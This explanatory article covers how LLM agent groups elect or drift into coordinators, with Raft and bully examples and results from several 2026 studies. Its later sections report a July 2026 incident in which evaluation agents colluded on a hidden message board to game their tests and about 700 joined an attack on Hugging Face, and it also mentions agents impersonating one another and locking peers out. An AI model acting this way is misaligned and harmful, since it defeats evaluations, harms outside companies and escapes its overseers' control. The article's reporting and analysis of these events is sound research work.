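# Commitment periods and role lock-in when AI agents elect their own coordinators

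## What a coordinator does and why the role can oscillate or lock in

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses actions, uses tools and exchanges messages over many steps. Developers sometimes run several agents as a group, for example to write software or control a team of robots. Such a group often has a coordinator, also called a leader, manager or orchestrator, which assigns work to the other agents or settles their disputes. In some groups the agents choose the coordinator and can choose again as the work goes on. The role may then change hands so often that the group wastes effort on the changes, or it may stay with an agent that does the job badly. To prevent needless changes, designers can add a commitment period, during which the agents cannot replace the coordinator or can do so only in an emergency. The period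 lasts for a set time or number of rounds, and it also protects a bad coordinator from being replaced.

### The coordinator's work

A coordinator first splits up the task. According to *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in agent systems, it then hands the parts to specialised worker agents, monitors their progress, and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. It usually merges the results as well. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of automated code review. One agent checks a proposed change for security holes, another checks test coverage, others check style and architecture, and a lead agent combines their findings into a single review. If the security agent finds a login flaw that matters to the architecture agent, the lead has to notice the connection and pass the finding on. Critical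 details often go missing after several such handoffs.

Another part of coordination is settling disputes. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents searching for the source of a groundwater contamination. Each agent could submit only one answer every 120 seconds. When two agents disagreed about whether one direction of the search was worth pursuing, a third announced that it would run a single test and explained beforehand what the result would mean for each side. It then ran the test and ended the team's search in that direction.

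A group of agents may not need a coordinator. Anthropic notes that agents without one may duplicate work or pursue contradictory approaches. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) finds that a coordinator makes planning more consistent, but the whole group stops if the coordinator fails. Experimental results are mixed. When Wang and colleagues put a manager in charge of teams that had previously shared a forum, the teams did worse on all three tasks reported, worse even than agents working alone. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager. But the managed workers also lost the forum and could no longer read each other's findings, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by the manager from the harm done by losing the forum. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, ran 25,000 tasks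 and found that agents working in a fixed order but choosing their own roles beat central coordination by 14 percent.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favorable result from a simulation where agents harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Elected leadership raised the welfare score by 55.4 percent and survival time by 128.6 percent. Those leaders proposed a harvesting policy but didn't assign work, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, the alternatives to a bad coordinator sometimes include having none, as well as having a better one.

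### Assigned, elected and emergent coordinators

In many deployed systems, a designer decides before the work starts which agent will coordinate. *InconLens* counts centrally coordinated systems among the most widely used in practice, and Anthropic recommends starting with a lead agent and subordinate workers for most uses. Some products don't allow the coordinator to change later. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool, the main session remains the lead for its lifetime and cannot transfer the role.

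An election here means any procedure by which the agents themselves choose which of them is coordinator. It may involve speeches and ballots, or just an exchange of messages that ends in agreement. The benchmark *AgentsNet* (2025) tests a minimal version in which the agents exchange messages and then each answers whether it is the leader. The group passes if exactly one answers yes. This tests whether the agents can agree on a single coordinator, but not whether they chose a good one. Most of the evidence on elections among language-model agents comes from experiments like this, games, simulations and robot trials. There is little evidence from systems in everyday use.

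An emergent coordinator is an agent that the others come to follow although no rule or vote gave it the role. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers studying teams with assigned roles ask how well the team performs within its structure, while those studying teams without them ask what structure arises from the agents' interactions. A strong emergent coordinator seems to be rare in small teams. Wang and colleagues examined 707 runs without roles, of which 149 contained at least eight instructions to a named teammate. One agent gave most of the instructions over the whole run in only five of those 149. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of incidents involving autonomous agents, describes a larger case in which one agent took over another's work and went on to direct hundreds of peers.

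### Three agents and one coding task

A small invented case shows how both problems arise. Agents A, B and C are adding refunds to an online shop. They need a new database table, code that connects to the payment company, and a page for the customer. In a good round, together they finish ten small tasks. After every round, an automatic test gives each agent a progress score, and the agent with the highest score coordinates the next round. All three are equally capable, but the scores are noisy, and an easy batch of tests can give any of them the highest score.

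The incumbent, the agent currently in the role, therefore has a one-in-three chance of keeping it each time. Over ten rounds, the role can change hands up to nine times, and on average it does so six times.

Every change has a price:

- **Lost context.** Agent A split the work in a particular way for reasons that sit in its own conversation history. B takes over without them. Claude Code has the same gap between a lead and its teammates: a new teammate receives written instructions, but Anthropic warns that the lead's conversation history does not carry over.
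- **Duplicated work.** B cannot tell that C has half finished the payment code, so it assigns the job to itself. If both then edit the same file, one overwrites the other's changes.
- **Contradictory orders.** A told C to store prices in whole cents, and C has already written code that does so. B tells the others to use decimals. The parts now fail when the group puts them together, and somebody has to find out why.

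Suppose all this reduces the group's output by five pieces of work per change. Six changes then reduce it by 30 pieces out of a possible 100, and since the agents are equally good, the group gets nothing in return. Oscillation means repeated changes of coordinator that lose the group more than they gain.

Oscillation can also cancel the benefit of switching to a better coordinator. Suppose the group would finish one more piece per round under A, but the scores are too noisy to show it. A would have to keep the role for five rounds to make up for the work lost in the change. With a two-in-three chance of losing the role after each round, A keeps it for one and a half rounds on average. Designers of distributed computer systems met this problem before there were language-model agents. *Omega Meets Paxos*, a paper on how networked computers choose a leader, extends its protocol to prevent the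 arbitrary demotion of a qualified leader, because leader changes slow down Paxos, a well-known method for getting computers to agree.

Now the agents adopt a commitment period of ten rounds. B happens to win the first vote. In round two it proves to be a bad coordinator. It keeps scheduling the payment code before the database table it depends on, and the others have to redo their work. Output falls from ten pieces a round to four. With eight rounds to go, the group will finish 32 more pieces under B. If A took over at once, the group would lose five pieces to the change but still finish 75. The commitment period therefore loses the group 43 pieces, whereas it saved an average of 30 when all three agents were equally good.

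That is role lock-in: a coordinator keeps the role although replacing it would serve the group better, after the cost of the change. In the example the test is a single inequality,

$$g \times r > c,$$

where *g* is the gain per round from the best available replacement, *r* is the number of rounds left, and *c* is the cost of the change. For B the left side is 6 × 8 = 48 and the right side is 5. The vote in round one was no mistake, given what the agents could know at the time. The avoidable loss begins once B's failure is plain and the rule still keeps it in place.

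A long stay in the role is not enough to show lock-in. If B had been weaker than A by only half a piece per round, replacing B would have gained the group four pieces and lost it five, so keeping B for all ten rounds would have been better. Keeping B would also have been better if A and C would have made the same mistake.

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a game in which each agent decides how much to pay into a common pool and an elected manager can reward or punish the others. When all five agents ran on the same model, no manager lost the role in 27 elections. The challengers were copies of the same model, so there is little reason to expect that one of them would have managed better, even though the result looks like extreme lock-in. The mixed groups provide stronger evidence of lock-in. They replaced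 their manager in only 4 of 48 elections, although other parts of the study found that some models managed better than others. Groups did well under Claude Sonnet 4.5, while GPT-4o cooperated reliably as a worker but was a mediocre manager. Even so, the election results alone do not show what each group would have earned under the losing candidate.

In all four changes, the role passed between Claude and Grok, which Seyedin and colleagues call "power oscillation". This is not clearly oscillation in the sense used here, because there were only four changes in 48 elections and the game has no penalty for changing managers.

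### Where lock-in comes from

A formal rule is the easiest source of lock-in to see because it is written down, like the ten-round term in the coding example. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built robot teams in which each robot runs its own language model, describes its abilities, bids for leadership and votes. The winner proposes how to divide the work. During a task, goals can shift, areas can become off limits, and robots can drop out or join. A rule that kept the winner in place for the whole task could leave the team with a leader that suited the role at the vote but no longer does. Softer rules, such as requiring a challenger to win by a certain margin, can cause a milder form of the same problem.

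Voters can keep a bad coordinator in place even when the rules allow them to replace it. In the mixed groups studied by Seyedin and colleagues, managers could stay without broad support because voters split their votes among several challengers and the role went to whoever had the most votes. With five voters, two votes are enough to win if the other three go to different candidates. A shorter term would not obviously help, since these groups already voted every five rounds.

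Agents may also vote based on something other than performance. In a leader-election game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), one agent labelled as a GPT model switched its support to a candidate with the same label and urged another GPT agent to do the same. If enough agents voted this way, an incumbent from the model family with the most agents could keep the role despite a lot of bad work.

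The last source is knowledge or access that only the incumbent has. It works partly by keeping evidence of the incumbent's performance from the other agents. In the simulation by Faulkner and colleagues, only the leader sees how much each agent has just harvested, and it writes the report that opens the group's discussion. The agents vote every cycle, so the leader has no multi-cycle term to protect it, but it can misreport the harvest to make its record look better. Rivals can challenge the report once the figures from earlier cycles become available, which reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it.

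Exclusive knowledge also makes a coordinator harder to replace. *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, by Farrell and Klemperer, describes the same effect in markets, where high switching costs tie customers to their early choices and hinder them from moving when another supplier becomes more efficient. Suppose the group in the coding example has no fixed term and has kept B through round six. By then, only B has the reasons for dozens of design decisions in its history, and only B has the password to the payment company's test account. Replacing B would now lose the group 30 pieces of work instead of five. A better coordinator would gain only 24 over the four remaining rounds, so on those figures the group should keep B.

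Whether this counts as lock-in depends on whether we count the loss from a poorly prepared handover or a well-prepared one. Keeping B is the correct decision at round six, but most of the 30 pieces the group would lose by changing coordinators are due to poor preparation. If B had kept a written record of its decisions and a second agent had held the password, the group would still have lost five pieces in the change, but replacing B would have left it 19 pieces better off. The loss from a well-prepared handover is the more useful figure for a designer, because otherwise a coordinator could make itself irreplaceable just by keeping poor notes.

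## How agents elect a coordinator

Engineers worked on elections among computers decades before language-model agents existed. A database often runs on a cluster, a group of machines that keep copies of the same data, so that it survives if one breaks. One machine, the leader, decides the order in which changes take effect, and the others copy its decisions. If there were two leaders, each could sell the same theatre seat to a different person. An election therefore has to produce exactly one leader, and every working machine has to know which one it is.

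### The bully algorithm

One of the oldest methods, the bully algorithm, dates from 1982. Each machine has a number, and the working machine with the highest number becomes leader. It assumes that every machine has a list of all the numbers and that messages arrive reliably within a known time, so a machine that doesn't reply must have crashed.

Suppose a cluster has machines 1 to 5, and machine 5, the leader, crashes. Machine 2 detects the crash first and sends an election message to machines 3, 4 and 5. Machines 3 and 4 answer, so machine 2 drops out and waits for a result. Machines 3 and 4 then send election messages to the higher-numbered machines. Machine 3 gets an answer from machine 4 and drops out too. Machine 4 gets no answer from machine 5, so it announces to everyone that it is the leader. If machine 4 crashed before the announcement, the waiting machines would start a new election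 after a set time.

Traffic grows quickly with cluster size. In the worst case, machine 1 notices the crash first, and the machines send 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 election messages, plus the answers and the final announcement. For *N* machines, the worst case is *N*(*N* − 1)/2 election messages.

When machine 5 restarts, it again has the highest number and takes the role back at once, even if machine 4 has been doing the job well. If machine 5 crashed and restarted every few minutes, the cluster would change leaders each time without any benefit.

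### A Raft election with five machines

Raft, a newer method that many databases use, elects a leader without ranking the machines. The leader regularly sends the others a heartbeat, a short message showing that it is still running. Each of the others has a timer, typically with a random length between 150 and 300 milliseconds, and restarts it whenever a heartbeat arrives. Raft also divides time into numbered terms. Every term begins with an election, and a machine can vote only once per term.

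Suppose machine 1 leads a cluster of five in term 7 and then goes silent:

1. The heartbeats stop. The timers of machines 2, 3, 4 and 5 have 240, 170, 290 and 205 milliseconds left to run.
2. After 170 milliseconds, machine 3's timer runs out. Machine 3 becomes a candidate, raises the term number to 8, votes for itself and asks the other four for their votes.
3. The requests reach machines 2, 4 and 5 a few milliseconds later, before their own timers run out. Each checks that it has not yet voted in term 8, and that machine 3's log, the record of all changes so far, is at least as up to date as its own. All three vote for machine 3.
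4. Machine 3 needs three votes out of five. It has them as soon as two replies arrive, and it starts sending heartbeats, which tell the others who the leader is and restart their timers.
5. If machine 1 had only lost its connection, it may still be acting as the leader of term 7 when it returns. The replies it gets carry the number 8, so it steps down and follows machine 3. In the meantime it could not complete any changes, because a change counts only once a majority of the machines have stored it.

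Two machines can never both win the same term, because each would need three of the five votes. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, and that machine has only one vote. This guarantee holds however badly the network behaves, as long as the machines follow the rules. The three-vote requirement also means that two machines cut off from the other three cannot elect a leader.

A term can also end without a winner. If the timers of machines 3 and 5 had run out almost together, machine 3 might have got machine 2's vote and machine 5 might have got machine 4's, leaving them tied at two votes each. The machines would then set new random timers, and the machine whose timer ran out first would start term 9. If the timers were identical, the tie could repeat forever.

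Changing leaders causes little delay here. A message usually takes between 0.5 and 20 milliseconds to reach the whole cluster, while a machine may run for weeks or months before it fails. In the coding example, by contrast, the group lost half a round's work each time it changed coordinators, and it could change them every round.

The bully algorithm selects a leader by ID number, and Raft only requires an up-to-date log, so neither method measures how well a machine leads. A Raft leader keeps the role until it crashes or loses its connection, so a slow one can stay if it keeps sending heartbeats. Common additions such as leases and pre-votes make leadership more stable but don't measure its quality either. This is mostly fine for a database, because any machine with an up-to-date log can do the job about equally well. The agents in the coding task differ much more as coordinators, and a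 random timer would be as likely to select B, which schedules the work in the wrong order, as A.

### Agreeing on one leader in conversation

Language-model agents could run Raft as ordinary code, but *AgentsNet* tests whether they can agree on a single leader by talking. Each agent can write only to its neighbours in a network. The agents exchange messages for 2*D* + 1 rounds, where *D* is the number of steps between the two most distant agents. If *D* is 3, they get seven rounds, enough for a message to cross the network and a reply to come back. The group passes only if exactly one agent then says it is the leader. The benchmark has 27 networks, nine each with 4, 8 and 16 agents, and all the agents in a run use the same model.

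| Model | Elections with exactly one leader |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 98% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% |
| o4-mini | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% |

Small differences near the top mean little, since a model that fails three of 27 elections scores 89 percent. The low scores are more informative. If each of *n* agents ignored all messages and answered yes with probability 1/*n*, exactly one would answer yes with probability (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>, which averages about 40 percent over the three group sizes. Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did much worse. All ten models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the table is a poor guide to what current models can do.

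Across the benchmark's five tasks, success generally fell as the networks grew from 4 to 16 agents. The researchers also ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, and at 100 its success rate was close to zero on every task, including leader election. Random answers would have produced a single leader about 37 percent of the time, so the agents did worse by trying to coordinate than they would have by answering at random.

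An easy solution is for the agents to pass along their unique names and let the first in alphabetical order lead, which is essentially the bully algorithm with names instead of numbers. Some agents tried something similar. In another of the benchmark's tasks, one agent opened by announcing "PRIORITY: 42" and asking its neighbours for their numbers. They understood the purpose, but two of them had picked the same number and a third had declined to take part. More generally, groups often settled on a method too late to carry it out, or individual agents followed a method without telling their neighbours.

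Agents also tended to accept whatever their neighbours told them. One task requires a set of coordinators such that every link in the network touches at least one of them. In a group of four where everyone could talk to everyone, three agents had correctly worked out that the group needed three coordinators. In the last round, the fourth falsely claimed that all links ran through it and that it should be the sole coordinator, and two of the three believed it. All three answered that they were not coordinators, and the fourth answered that it was. The group failed that task, but the same answers would have earned full marks in the leader-election task, where an agent can win with a false claim as long as nobody else claims the role.

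### Robots that vote on plans and speeches

In Yu and colleagues' system, voters do compare the candidates. The teams combine up to four kinds of robot: an arm fixed to a table, a wheeled robot with an arm, a wheeled robot without one, and a drone with a suction gripper. They find objects scattered around a house, then pack them into a tray, sort them by colour or stack them into a sandwich.

Before the vote, each robot writes a campaign speech and a plan for dividing the work, and reads what the others have written. It then casts one vote, which may be for itself. The robot with the most votes wins. If there is a tie for first place, the robots see the count and vote again. If three rounds produce no winner, a separate language model acts as referee and picks one. About 80 percent of elections had a winner in the first round, and fewer than 4 percent went to the referee.

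The wheeled robot with an arm won the election in most teams that had one, and the drone often won in teams that didn't. The robots seem to vote for the most capable member, since these two types can reach more places and do more things than their teammates. But a robot that can open a fridge isn't necessarily good at planning for others, which is the leader's job. At fixed intervals, the robots report their progress and the leader uses the reports to make a new plan, though each robot still chooses its own actions.

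The team votes once, before the work starts, and the winner keeps the role for the whole episode. In teams running on a small model that Yu and colleagues had trained for these tasks, the success rate was 85 percent with a leader and 72 percent without one when nothing changed during the task. When the goal changed midway, it was 80 percent with a leader and 60 percent without one. Having a leader raised the success rate by 4 to 12 percentage points when an area became off limits or a robot joined or dropped out.

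It is much less clear whether the teams elected the right leader. Yu and colleagues repeated the packing task with half the votes replaced by random ones. With a fixed goal, success fell from 83 to 78 percent in teams with two kinds of robot and from 71 to 70 percent with three kinds, and it stayed at 100 percent with four. The largest drop amounts to one more failure in 18 trials. When the goal changed midway, the random votes made no difference to the success rate.

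Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the team can tolerate some bad votes, because the robots act on their own observations and the leader keeps updating the plan. That may be right, but there are two other possible explanations. A random vote can pick the robot that would have won anyway, and in a team of two it does so half the time. Most of the robots may also have led about equally well, since they all run on the same model. In that case, the choice of leader would hardly matter as long as the team had one. Having each robot lead the same task in turn would help to tell these explanations apart.

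A single election is hardest to defend when the team changes. Three-robot teams succeeded in 85 percent of trials after losing the drone, but in only 63 percent after losing the wheeled robot with an arm. For four-robot teams, the figures were 93 and 76 percent. Most teams elect the wheeled robot with an arm, and the rules don't provide for a second election if it drops out. But it is also the most versatile robot, so losing it would have hurt the team even if another robot had been leading.

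### Voting by model family

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents had to elect a representative. Each group drew its agents from three to five families of openly available models, such as Qwen and Gemma. According to their instructions, the winner would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would relay human orders to the others. In every round, each agent voted for one candidate, possibly itself, and sent a message to two other agents. A candidate needed at least 75 percent of the votes to win, and the group failed if nobody reached that within 20 rounds. The agents had very little basis for choosing, since there was no right answer and no agent gained anything if a member of its own family won.

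The researchers varied only what they told the agents about each other. In some runs, the agents saw no labels. In others, they saw every agent's true model family. In a third set, they saw family names shuffled so that every label was false. Other runs used colours instead of family names. Each configuration had 50 runs.

To detect blocs, the researchers recorded how often an agent's next vote matched the vote of an agent that had just written to it. An algorithm grouped the agents that tended to agree, and the researchers scored how closely these groups matched the labels, from near 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The score was between 0.02 and 0.08 without labels, between 0.24 and 0.53 with true labels, and between 0.18 and 0.35 with false ones. Colours also produced blocs.

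When the family labels were false, the blocs followed the labels much more closely than the true families. This suggests that the similar writing of models from the same family does not explain the agreement on its own. The agents mostly could not tell that their labels were wrong, and repeated them 78 percent of the time when asked which family they belonged to. Still, the highest score was 0.53, well short of 1, so agents often agreed across family lines too.

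Labels also changed how the agents campaigned. In groups of 12 with true labels, about 60 percent of messages named a model family, compared with none when there were no labels. In one run with false labels, a Qwen model labelled Nemotron presented itself as a neutral choice between the GPT and Qwen blocs.

All this made the elections slower and less likely to succeed:

| Agents | Labels | Elections with a winner | Average rounds | Average tokens |
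|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 100% | 6.9 | 91,000 |
| 9 | true family | 96% | 9.8 | 161,000 |
| 12 | none | 99% | 7.2 | 114,000 |
| 12 | true family | 86% | 10.5 | 208,000 |
| 25 | none | 99% | 7.9 | 216,000 |
| 25 | true family | 84% | 10.9 | 403,000 |

An election with labels used nearly twice as many tokens as one without. Tokens are the pieces of text a model produces, and they largely determine what a run costs.

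The 75 percent threshold probably explains why blocs mainly caused delay. In a group of nine agents, a winner needs seven votes, so if the group has three families of three, any one family can block the other two. The robot teams' rule, under which the candidate with the most votes wins, would cause less delay but could let the largest family choose the leader alone. A high threshold protects a group from a leader with narrow support, but the election takes more rounds and tokens.

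In a second version of the game, it mattered who won because the elected leader's answer to a difficult science question became the group's answer. The agents discussed the question while they voted. In groups of nine, the success rate fell from 82 percent without labels to 75 percent with true ones, and in groups of 12 it fell from 72 to 64 percent. An election without a winner again counted as a failure, so the drop is not entirely due to worse leaders. One run shows how a worse leader can win. A Qwen agent had the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. A round later, it had adopted the wrong answer too. The agent it had voted for eventually won with seven of nine votes, and the group got the question wrong.

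The proposed remedy is to hide the model families from the agents and show them only descriptions of abilities that matter for the task. The software that runs the group can still record the family names.

### What the voters know about a candidate

Hiding family labels stops voters from choosing a candidate because of its label, but they still need a good basis for their choice. Suppose A, B and C hold an election before the first round of the coding task. If they can see the labels and B and C share one, that alone could bring B two of the three votes. If all they want is a single leader, B is as good a choice as any. Voting on ability doesn't help much either, because all three agents write code equally well.

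The plans are more useful. If B's plan puts the payment code before the database table it depends on, A or C might notice the mistake before voting. Yu and colleagues' procedure gives voters this kind of evidence, and neither of the other two experiments with language models requires it. But a plan is also meant to win votes. In the robot teams, every candidate ran on the same model, so none had much advantage in writing one. In a group with several models, the agent that writes the most convincing plan may not be the best coordinator, and voters would have trouble telling in advance.

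A record of how each candidate has coordinated before would help most, but a new group doesn't have one. The first vote is therefore partly a guess under any of these procedures.

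## How a coordinator arises without an election

A group can also end up with a coordinator without a vote. One agent starts handing out work, others accept it, and after a while they come back to the same agent for more. When the agents run on different models, the strongest may take over. It is harder to explain how one agent becomes the coordinator when they all start out almost identical.

### How identical agents become unequal

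*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how alike agents can be. Agents running on the same model began building a game at the same moment, and 18 of 30 gave their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, the same name. Agents differ only in the model, the software around it and their context, which is the text the model receives as input when it acts. If the model and the software are the same, only the context can set one agent apart. Contexts diverge as soon as one agent arrives earlier, receives a different message or inherits another agent's notes.

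Agents can settle on a coordinator by ID number alone. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave the agents in each group the same instructions and equal shares of the data, and numbered them from 0. When 20 agents had to find the largest number in the combined data, nearly all the messages went to Agent 0, although no instruction put it in charge. This is probably because agents that reason alike all see the lowest number as the obvious choice. The result resembles that of the bully algorithm, except that the lowest number wins instead of the highest.

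An agent can also gain influence by speaking first. *When Order Matters* (2026) describes debates in which one strong agent and two weak ones spoke in turn. The strong agent's influence on the final majority answer was 21 percentage points higher when it spoke first than when it spoke last. In the two-sided debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opened won more often than chance, whichever side it argued. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents negotiate meeting times, the first speaker often set the terms by proposing times, but speaking first brought it no material benefit. Its average excess cost was 1.84, compared with 1.86 for the others.

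Later agents may then copy earlier ones. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices better than the options' own appeal did. Those agents were not choosing leaders, but a group could settle on a coordinator in the same way, with each newcomer turning to the agent that others already consult.

*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the networks that agents form when they choose their own contacts. Preferential attachment means that agents with many links attract more of them. Suppose A, B and C, the three equally capable agents from the coding task, have each answered one question from newcomers. The chance that agent *i* gets the next question is its share of all the questions answered so far:

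$$p_i = \frac{q_i}{q_A + q_B + q_C}.$$

All three agents start with a one in three chance of getting the next question. If A gets it, A's chance rises to two in four, and if A gets the one after that, to three in five. In the long run, the busiest agent receives about 61 percent of the questions on average. Luck alone decides which agent that is, so if C were the best of the three, the group might never find out. The network study therefore separates dominance that follows capability from central positions that shut capable agents out.

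Free interaction doesn't always produce a single leader. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), almost all the agents were in contact during the first hours, but after 65 hours the core of the network consisted of a few pairs. Such pairs formed again when the researchers repeated the run, so chance alone doesn't explain them. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) describes a shifting "proto-hierarchy" among 9 to 25 agents over about an hour. Those agents could see each other's scores and a ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that this display may have created the hierarchy.

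### The message board of July 2026

A much larger case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave messages for one another and began using it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they worked together on other ways to get a passing score. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

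Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined how the agents involved in an attack organised themselves (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 95 percent of the agents ran on the same unreleased research model, so differences between models explain little of the hierarchy that formed.

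The board's founder posted its first message, a request for help, on the evening of 8 July. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Another board was about five hours older, but far fewer agents used it, so being first was not enough to attract a following.

About ten hours after the founder's message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, so it could work for longer. It mentioned its budget and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent a dossier of its findings and projects, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. This was a handover, the transfer of a role with the plans and records the successor needs, but the two agents arranged it themselves and the rest had no say. The successor immediately dropped one line of inquiry because the dossier showed that somebody had already covered it.

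The successor saw that many agents were duplicating each other's work and decided to delegate. A typical assignment named the recipient, described the work, listed related work that others were handling and asked for a report. The successor had sent 31 assignments by about one in the afternoon of its first day, and it eventually sent hundreds. Recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. When one project stalled, the successor revived it by appointing a series of owners and telling them to recruit helpers.

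Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. If 100 agents had shared the assigning equally, each would have sent 1 percent. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work from the successor, either directly or through a chain of other agents. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent. The 10 percent estimate is also uncertain, because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to sort the messages, and those agents made mistakes.

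The successor lost its dominance as its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent by 11 July, when most of the board turned to the attack on Hugging Face. One agent announced the new project and set up a place on the board to organise it. Another made a technical breakthrough that afternoon and quickly became one of the main coordinators. Nobody had to remove the successor, which was sending fewer assignments by then, while the agents leading the new project sent more. This is the opposite of role lock-in, although there is no way to tell whether the new coordinators were better.

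The successor had the dossier, a large budget and a habit of delegating all at once, so it is hard to say which advantage mattered most. The budget probably made the other two more useful, since an agent about to stop could not have followed up on hundreds of assignments. But other agents on the board became coordinators without a dossier from the founder, so inheriting a record is at most one way into the role.

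### Why the others accepted assignments

Nothing forced an agent to do what the successor asked. Most of the agents wanted the same thing, so agreeing was easy. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might have made them treat a peer's message as an instruction. The investigation did not test this.

An assignment was rarely the whole reason for taking part. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system list the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. According to its labels, 25 were motivated at least partly by an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 hoped to learn how the test was scored. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the project already suited them, and the coordinators had less power over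 them than one might infer from the number of assignments.

Some agents complied against their own interest. The successor told certain long-running agents to find others with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One recruit agreed, reasoning that it should "obey collective", but later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others. The recruit was reluctant but reasoned that fairness required it to keep its word, and it apparently decided to go ahead.

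### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents also developed customs for sharing files and equipment. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, post a "hold" to make others wait, or veto a plan. These customs spread authority among many agents, each in charge of a small area.

In one team, agent B owned a shared file that only it was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. A teammate, D, had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. D remembered that another teammate in a similar situation had waited a while and then acted, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D put the backup in place. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over and promised to hold off on its own changes.

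The countdown worked somewhat like a lease, a right that expires unless its holder renews it in time. But a lease has a fixed length that everyone knows beforehand, whereas D had to estimate a reasonable wait from one earlier case. The arrangement also depended on B's cooperation, because if B had returned partway through and started writing again, B and D could have overwritten each other's work.

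Another agent announced a riskier step and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. The others were busy with their own work and would have had to find the message, understand it and reply in that time. Nobody replied, and the agent proceeded as though the group had agreed, but silence is evidence of consent only if the others had a real chance to answer.

Vetoes did work when an agent asked for an answer. One agent wanted to email a stranger to request access to data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea.

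Holds were less reliable, because the board could not enforce them. One agent found that somebody had changed shared files despite its hold. Any agent could also post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action. Agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature proves that a message comes from the same agent as before, but not that the agent has any right to give orders. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

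These agents mostly shared a goal. Anthropic tested what happens when agents don't, by telling each of three agents to rewrite the same program in a different language without mentioning the other agents. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by revoking the others' access. Mythos 5, one of the models tested, reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, though in some of those one agent first locked the others out. An agent that wins by locking the others out controls the work, but it is not an emergent coordinator, because the others have not come to follow it.

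### What happened when the coordinators stopped

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. An AI system had identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack, and all eleven were gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the runs, because so many stopped together and the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, but they could not establish the cause. The successor's record also ends soon after it seemed to lose interest in the attack, and it may have used up its budget.

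Activity on the board then fell sharply. It would be easy to conclude that the group could not function without its coordinators, but several other things changed too:

- Many ordinary agents stopped along with the coordinators, and they could no longer post or do any work either.
- The attack had not turned up what the agents were looking for, so those that remained had less reason to continue.
- On 13 July, Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out of its systems.

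The peak before the fall was also unusually high, because OpenAI had launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. A fairer test would take a case where only the coordinators stopped and compare the work done per surviving agent before and after.

On 13 July, after the loss of all eleven, another agent on the board was coordinating a separate hacking project and possibly what remained of the attack. It was the first to sign its messages, apparently so that others could tell its orders from an impostor's. Little is known about how well it did the job or what it knew of its predecessors' plans.

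### Whether an emergent leader helps

It is unclear from the incident whether the hierarchy was useful to the agents. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did some things a single agent could not have done, but found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents still had not found the general method they wanted for getting a passing score.

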